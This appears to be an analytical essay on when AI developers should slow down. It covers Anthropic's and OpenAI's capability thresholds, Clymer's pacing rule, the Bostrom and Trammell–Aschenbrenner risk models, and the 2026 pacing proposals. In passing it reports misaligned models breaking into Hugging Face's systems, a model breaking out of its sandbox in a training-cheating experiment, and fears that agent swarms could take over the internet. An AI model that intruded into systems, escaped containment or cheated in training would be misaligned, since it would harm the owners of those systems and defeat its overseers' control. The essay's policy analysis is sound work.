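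A developer that follows Clymer's threefold rule or Anthropic's twofold one therefore can't tell where it stands from the 26% figure. The rise from under 1% in February is still a useful indicator, because it shows that people are handing over work quickly and need better ways to check it.

A developer needs to measure the pace of its progress separately. METR measured Anthropic's pace using the company's internal version of Epoch's index of general model ability. It found a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). For progress more broadly, Mowshowitz gives METR's central estimate as an acceleration of about twofold, with a range from 1.3 to 3. That range is too wide to show whether a company has passed a twofold threshold.

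### How Anthropic crossed its research threshold

Anthropic's account changed quickly in the autumn. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the company's securities filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the research threshold, judging by its overall pace and the models it expected to build, not by its current models. One day earlier, it had reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows the company to count a doubling that it expects but hasn't yet observed.

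The summer's figures show that the judgement was close. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated from figures in the private version that it was 1.97. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

Anthropic shortened the delay *d* in the inequality by acting on expectations. Scores for finished models always lag behind the research that produced them, so a company that waits for a clear trend will act late. But acting on expectations makes the rule depend on forecasts, which it was supposed to avoid, and outsiders can't check these forecasts. Anthropic's forecasts for future models were among the material that METR could not publish, and the filing has no information about which models the company has in mind or when it expects them.

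On 10 November only some of the promised measures were ready. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company had finished its automated search for jailbreaks five weeks earlier. METR had also reviewed the research section of the company's Risk Report. The central records were not due for another seven weeks, and most of the wider security improvements were not due until July 2027.

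Anthropic got this far because its roadmap set dates for these projects. If it had waited for the threshold, it would have started all of them in November. Because it started early, it missed its own threshold on the records by only weeks. But SL4, which it recommends to the whole industry at this point, requires much more work.

A company that writes its own threshold can also change it. In February, Anthropic wrote that ruling out an earlier version of this threshold took judgments "more subjective than we would like". It reworded the threshold in April and July, and the July change made it harder to reach in at least one situation. But Anthropic published both changes with reasons, which makes quiet manipulation difficult, and it declared the threshold met in November, sooner than the observed data required.

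### OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating

The cyber threshold gives a cleaner test because outsiders could run the same kind of trial on successive models. AISI tests whether a model can carry out an attack from beginning to end on simulated company networks. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of the networks AISI had at the time. AISI reported that it completed one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10. The networks were small and undefended, and the model started with a foothold inside.

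In July, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models appeared to have reached OpenAI's Critical level. For cyberattacks, Critical means roughly that a model can, without human help, find and exploit serious unknown flaws in well-protected systems or carry out new kinds of attack on them. OpenAI had rated its models up to GPT-5.6 Sol as High, but with GPT-6 Astra it concluded that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capabilities.

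Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, supports the view that this model was a large step up. On hard challenges involving real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 39%, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On easy ones, it was 63%, compared with 14%. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult class.

Irregular also tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack, including planning, adapting and recovering from failed steps. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also solved 20 of 22 narrower tasks at least once. These results fit OpenAI's cautious wording, because Astra was much more capable than Sol but still failed the most difficult challenges.

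A Critical rating obliges OpenAI to have sufficient safeguards during development as well as at release. Fortune described a stricter commitment, in which OpenAI had pledged to pause development until it had worked out better controls. A pause takes almost no time to prepare, so it is well suited to being triggered by a capability threshold. The 2025 framework defined the threshold with some care but left much of the response unspecified, including the controls that would end a pause.

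Suppose a company had used Mythos Preview's success on the institute's networks as its trigger, and eight months later a model was able to break into well-defended networks. In that time, the company could have finished a six-month project such as B, but only a third of C.

OpenAI also acted when it suspected a model might be Critical, without waiting for proof. Like Anthropic's use of expectations, this gains time, and outsiders can check a suspicion more easily than an expectation by testing the model. But if the experts who spoke to Fortune in July were right, OpenAI still recognised the crossing late.

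### Choosing between a date and a threshold

A developer can use the inequality to choose between a date and a threshold. If even a pessimistic estimate of the warning exceeds a project's lead time, the project can wait until a measured capability reaches a threshold. Stricter filters on a model's answers, more monitoring of its actions and a pause in training can all wait in this way, provided that staff have already built and rehearsed them. If the warning is too short, the project needs a start date, which for C is now.

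Many projects fall in between, and for those a developer can set both a date and a capability threshold. It could start B when AI leads half of its research work or on 1 March 2027, whichever comes first. Work would then begin by March even if the company's tests stop working or its managers argue for months about whether they have crossed the threshold, and it would begin sooner if progress is faster than expected. The company will sometimes start too early, but that is a small loss for a project that takes six months.

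Such a rule should also name the measurement, the person who decides and the first step that person will order. It can also cover progress that is slower than expected. If AI still leads only a quarter of the research at the end of 2028, the developer has good reason to move some staff back to projects that take five years.

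## Should major spending on safety wait while a developer advances its models?

Clymer's most disputed rule is that a developer should build at nearly full speed and let safety work slow it by no more than about 5%. This rule also depends on AI capabilities, and the developer should expect to slow down considerably once AI research has accelerated about threefold.

The 5% limit applies to lost speed rather than spending, so a company could hire fifty safety researchers and stay within it, provided their experiments don't take too many chips or senior engineers away from the next model. Over two years, a 5% loss of speed delays a given level of capability by five or six weeks. The rule therefore mainly excludes long pauses, large transfers of computing power, and measures that hamper every researcher every day. For instance, the company can prepare an isolated network but can't move everyone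 onto it yet.

### Why go fast first?

Clymer weighs what a company gains by advancing its models against what it loses. Better models can do more of the safety research, and they make that research more relevant because they are closer to the dangerous systems. They also allow more convincing demonstrations of the risks. A leading company attracts more investment and chips, and has more influence on governments, other companies and the public. But its models might do harm, its progress pushes rivals to hurry, its warnings sound less credible, and it has fewer chips left for safety.

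He thinks these costs are small while models are still weak. In January 2025, he also saw little political will to coordinate, so he expected any company that slowed down to do so alone.

Later, the balance shifts in favor of spending on safety. Rivalry becomes more dangerous as models improve, and people become more willing to restrain it. The gains from advancing the models also shrink. A company can't get reliable research from a stronger model if its safety methods haven't kept up. A few more months at full speed add few chips and little influence, and a more capable model adds little to a demonstration that already convinces people.

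In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei similarly argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. He believes an extra year or two with models like today's could greatly reduce the risk.

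Amodei's company was building quickly throughout those years, so he has a stake in this conclusion. Anthropic's experiment on cheating in training supports him, though, because a model from 2023 could hardly have broken out of its sandbox. His argument is weaker for security, because shielded buildings and new chip features take years to build however capable the models are, and work begun in 2023 would be producing results about now.

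### After the threefold acceleration

For the later period, Clymer's first choice is a coordinated pause, which would let society benefit from AI that rivals human experts before anyone builds far stronger AI.

If no pause is plausible and a leading company automates its research instead, it only needs automated researchers that are at least as trustworthy and capable as its staff, including in judgement. Those systems can then do the remaining work of making superhuman AI safe. If the company keeps competing, it can continue its safety research and acquire more chips, and it can still stop later.

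A company about to fall decisively behind has less time. If it trails by six months and the leader fully automates its research, the trailing company may have only a few months of influence left. Clymer therefore recommends that it give up the race and press governments to intervene. Giving up the race makes its warning more credible, because officials might otherwise suspect that it wants to hold back the leader to catch up.

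This last suggestion has a weakness, because a company with little left to lose sends a weak signal. One reader of Clymer's plan guessed there was perhaps a 15% chance that the major players would listen if the leading company shut down after a dangerous incident, and thought they would ignore a company further behind.

### Three objections

One objection is that moving quickly intensifies the rivalry that makes speed seem necessary. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic calls its strategy a "calculated bet" that safety-focused companies should be at the frontier if powerful AI is coming regardless. The bet looks worse if their presence makes powerful AI come sooner. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that being ahead accelerates the field.

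He replies that a leader also pulls others towards safer practices. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done this. That is one executive's account of his own company's influence, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

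The company might also fail to slow down in time. Anthropic and OpenAI both had trouble telling whether they had crossed their own thresholds, and the money that speed brings in makes it harder to stop. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic listed its shares in November and that they soon fell temporarily below the offer price. Investors who paid for growth will expect the next model on time, though Anthropic did postpone a training run the month it listed. A company can protect itself by setting its triggers for slowing down in advance and letting outsiders check them.

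A company that sells AI has a financial motive to believe that it should build AI quickly, but critics also see a selfish motive when a company asks for limits. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that Anthropic can't afford to lose its place in an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps growing at an extraordinary rate. Because either policy could be self-serving, suspicion about motives can't show which one is right. A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its sincerity. Clymer's rule requires almost no sacrifice until research has accelerated threefold, so the main test of a company's sincerity is how it behaves at that point.

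### Bostrom's model of the best time to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has modelled the timing of AI for people who are alive today. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately with a probability *x* of killing everyone would lengthen the average life if

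(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

People can also wait while safety work makes the launch less dangerous. Let *P* be the risk at launch, *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m* the rate at which people die in the meantime, here 1/40 a year. Another year of waiting lowers the risk by about *rP*. It costs about *m*(1 − *P*), which is the share of people who would have survived the launch but die before it. If we ignore the small value of the extra year of ordinary life, the gain equals the cost when

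*P* = *m*/(*m* + *r*).

The table applies this simplified formula to a system that starts with a 50% risk.

| Share of remaining risk that safety work removes each year | Risk at which to launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9 years |
| 50% | 3.5% | 4 years |
| 90% | 1.1% | 1.7 years |

The longest waits make sense when safety work progresses at a moderate rate, because waiting achieves little if the work is almost useless and needn't last long if it is very fast. Bostrom's fuller calculations show the same pattern. In his models, people should wait longer if they dislike gambling with their lives and less if they expect a much better life afterwards.

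The result closest to Clymer's rule comes from a version of Bostrom's model in which the speed of safety progress changes. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its forerunners. Once they have the real system, they can test it and use its help, so Bostrom assumes very rapid progress for some weeks or months and fast progress for about another year. After that, the easy problems run out and progress slows. For many settings, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then hold it back for months or a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some settings, it is even better to speed up AGI development so that safety work on the real system can start sooner.

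He adds safety tests that usually catch a very dangerous system but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best plan then has no fixed length. The developer launches fairly soon if the system keeps passing and continues working on it if it keeps failing. This helps only if the developer is willing to base the decision on the results.

Before taking the model as support for Clymer's rule, a developer should check whose interests it counts. Bostrom's case for haste rests mostly on the roughly 170,000 people who die every day, and he leaves out future generations. Clymer's developer cares only about extreme catastrophes, so its *m* would be the yearly chance that something else causes one first, assuming that a successful launch would prevent it.

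Suppose that safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. If the chance of a catastrophe from another cause is 0.1% a year, then under the formula the company should wait until its own risk is below 1%. Starting from a risk of 50%, that takes about 38 years. If a reckless rival has a 10% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, the company should launch immediately, even at a risk of 50%. So for a company with this aim, the reason to hurry comes almost entirely from its rivals, and a dependable agreement with them would remove most of it.

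Bostrom does not derive a policy from the model, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may conclude it was pointless and refuse a later one. Work might move to less careful companies or to the military. Chips and algorithms could continue to improve during a pause, making progress afterwards more abrupt. The first danger is a reason to wait before slowing down, which Clymer favours, but the last is a reason to avoid a long pause at any stage.

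### Does faster progress lower the total risk?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner, two economists at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that faster technological progress can improve civilisation's chance of survival. They assume that each level of technology carries some yearly risk of destroying civilisation. If the world has to pass through a stage with a 1% yearly risk, the chance of catastrophe is about 18% if the stage lasts 20 years and about 10% if it lasts 10. Faster progress therefore lowers the total risk, as long as later stages eventually become safe. If they don't, a catastrophe eventually happens at any speed.

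Some researchers expect later stages to be safer because richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for protection. On this view, risk rises at first and falls later, so acceleration brings the safer period forward.

The argument applies when all technologies, including protective ones, speed up together. A developer at full speed mostly advances one technology, so a counterexample in the paper fits this case better. In it, technology makes the world more dangerous while separate protections improve on a fixed schedule, dividing the yearly danger by (1 + *t*)² after *t* years. If the danger from technology grows as √(1 + *t*), the total risk is finite and civilisation has about a 14% chance of surviving indefinitely. If technology speeds up so that the danger grows faster than 1 + *t*, and the protections stay on schedule, that chance is zero.

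Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider risks that come from advancing to a new level of technology rather than from staying at one. Each new generation of AI might be an experiment with a fixed chance of disaster. Running the same experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk, and rushing them could raise it. Launching a new AI system is more like such an experiment than like a long period of danger such as a nuclear standoff. The paper therefore gives an AI company only weak support for going fast.

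### How positions moved in 2026

By Cotra's estimates, Anthropic was close to Clymer's threefold threshold in October 2026, so the early period is ending about now at the most advanced company. The companies' public positions changed at about the same time.

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. It warned that AI might be able to design its own successor before most institutions were ready. Stokel-Walker (2026) wrote in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that the company wanted AI developers, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if that happened.

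On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later suggested that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to strengthen its defences.

A week later, employees of the leading companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,200 by the next day, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the whole frontier. Their reason, quoted in Mowshowitz's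 post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, is that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is in effect the doubt Clymer raised. Mowshowitz stresses that they aren't asking anyone to change pace now.

In an early September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state laws on AI safety called on the companies to immediately establish a mutually agreed pacing framework.

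In his September essay, Amodei went further than the employees' letter and said that developers must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that he feared a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed placing evaluators with employee-like access inside every frontier company, coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

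VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Altman agreed within hours, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and wider pacing of frontier AI development. For the speed limit, he suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much stronger new model to improve future ones. The government could also block training or releases.

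Altman and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman published a memo the same day arguing for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to prove their safeguards work before each further step.

### How much time would the proposals buy?

Anthropic adopted a shorter waiting period of 14 days as an experiment. It also put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long such measures would delay two milestones. The estimates are medians of wide distributions and assume that developers apply the wait throughout the period of rapid acceleration.

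| Waiting period | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

With two extra months, the team in the running example could repair the current model (A), and with three it could finish the misalignment study (D). The methods for checking AI research (B) would need more than five extra months, and protecting the model weights (C) takes two years.

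In the same model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous AI by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. But the delay also let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, according to The Straits Times, which reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That count doesn't measure how serious the issues were. Still, a developer that judged the delay only by how long it postponed dangerous AI would overlook most of its benefit.

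The mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the offer is far too small. He assumes six more generations of models before Anthropic loses control, so a 14-day wait for each adds up to 84 days. Even that total is generous, because it assumes all progress stops during each wait. He objects most to Anthropic's refusal to adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever others do.

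### Does slowing alone achieve little?

A developer that pauses alone can't delay the most advanced models by much more than its lead. Suppose it is three months ahead of its closest rival and pauses for six. The most advanced models get no better for three months, and then the rival moves ahead. During the last three months, the pause still gives the developer more time to make its own models safe, but it no longer delays the most advanced ones.

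This assumes that the rival will not change course. Clymer had good reason to expect that in early 2025, but the heads of the main competitors have since said that they favour some form of pacing. Such statements are easy to make, and VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. The embedded evaluators are slightly better evidence that rivals may change course. Anthropic committed to them on its own, and Amodei notes that the White House accord then advocated similar steps across the industry. But the accord is voluntary, and the other companies might have agreed to it without Anthropic's commitment.

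How much these small steps matter depends on how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks a year or two could make a great difference, and rival companies in the same country might be able to arrange a delay that long among themselves. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, far more than the American lead over China, so only an international agreement could provide enough time. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If negotiations failed and China kept racing, he would resume research as slowly as he could without losing the race. He thinks a national pause would be useful mainly because it might lead to an agreement.

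David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, questions the motives of developers who ask others to slow down with them. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without demanding anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He wanted product liability, rather than a system of official approval, to discipline the companies. In November he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry's leaders shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many businesses that build small custom models cannot.

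That is a reasonable objection to assessments and audits if a law requires them of everyone. It is a much weaker objection to the waiting period, which would cover only frontier models with significantly greater capabilities. A law limited to such models would spare most small firms, but VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, which users can download and customise until few safeguards remain.

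The accusation of regulatory capture also gives a developer a reason to slow down before any law requires it. A company that adopts a 60-day wait on its own bears the whole burden and places none on start-ups, so its request for a law is harder to dismiss as self-serving. Clymer expected mainly companies that give up the race to gain this credibility, but a leader can gain some of it from a limited slowdown. Anthropic's 14-day wait is only a small part of what it asks the law to impose on everyone.
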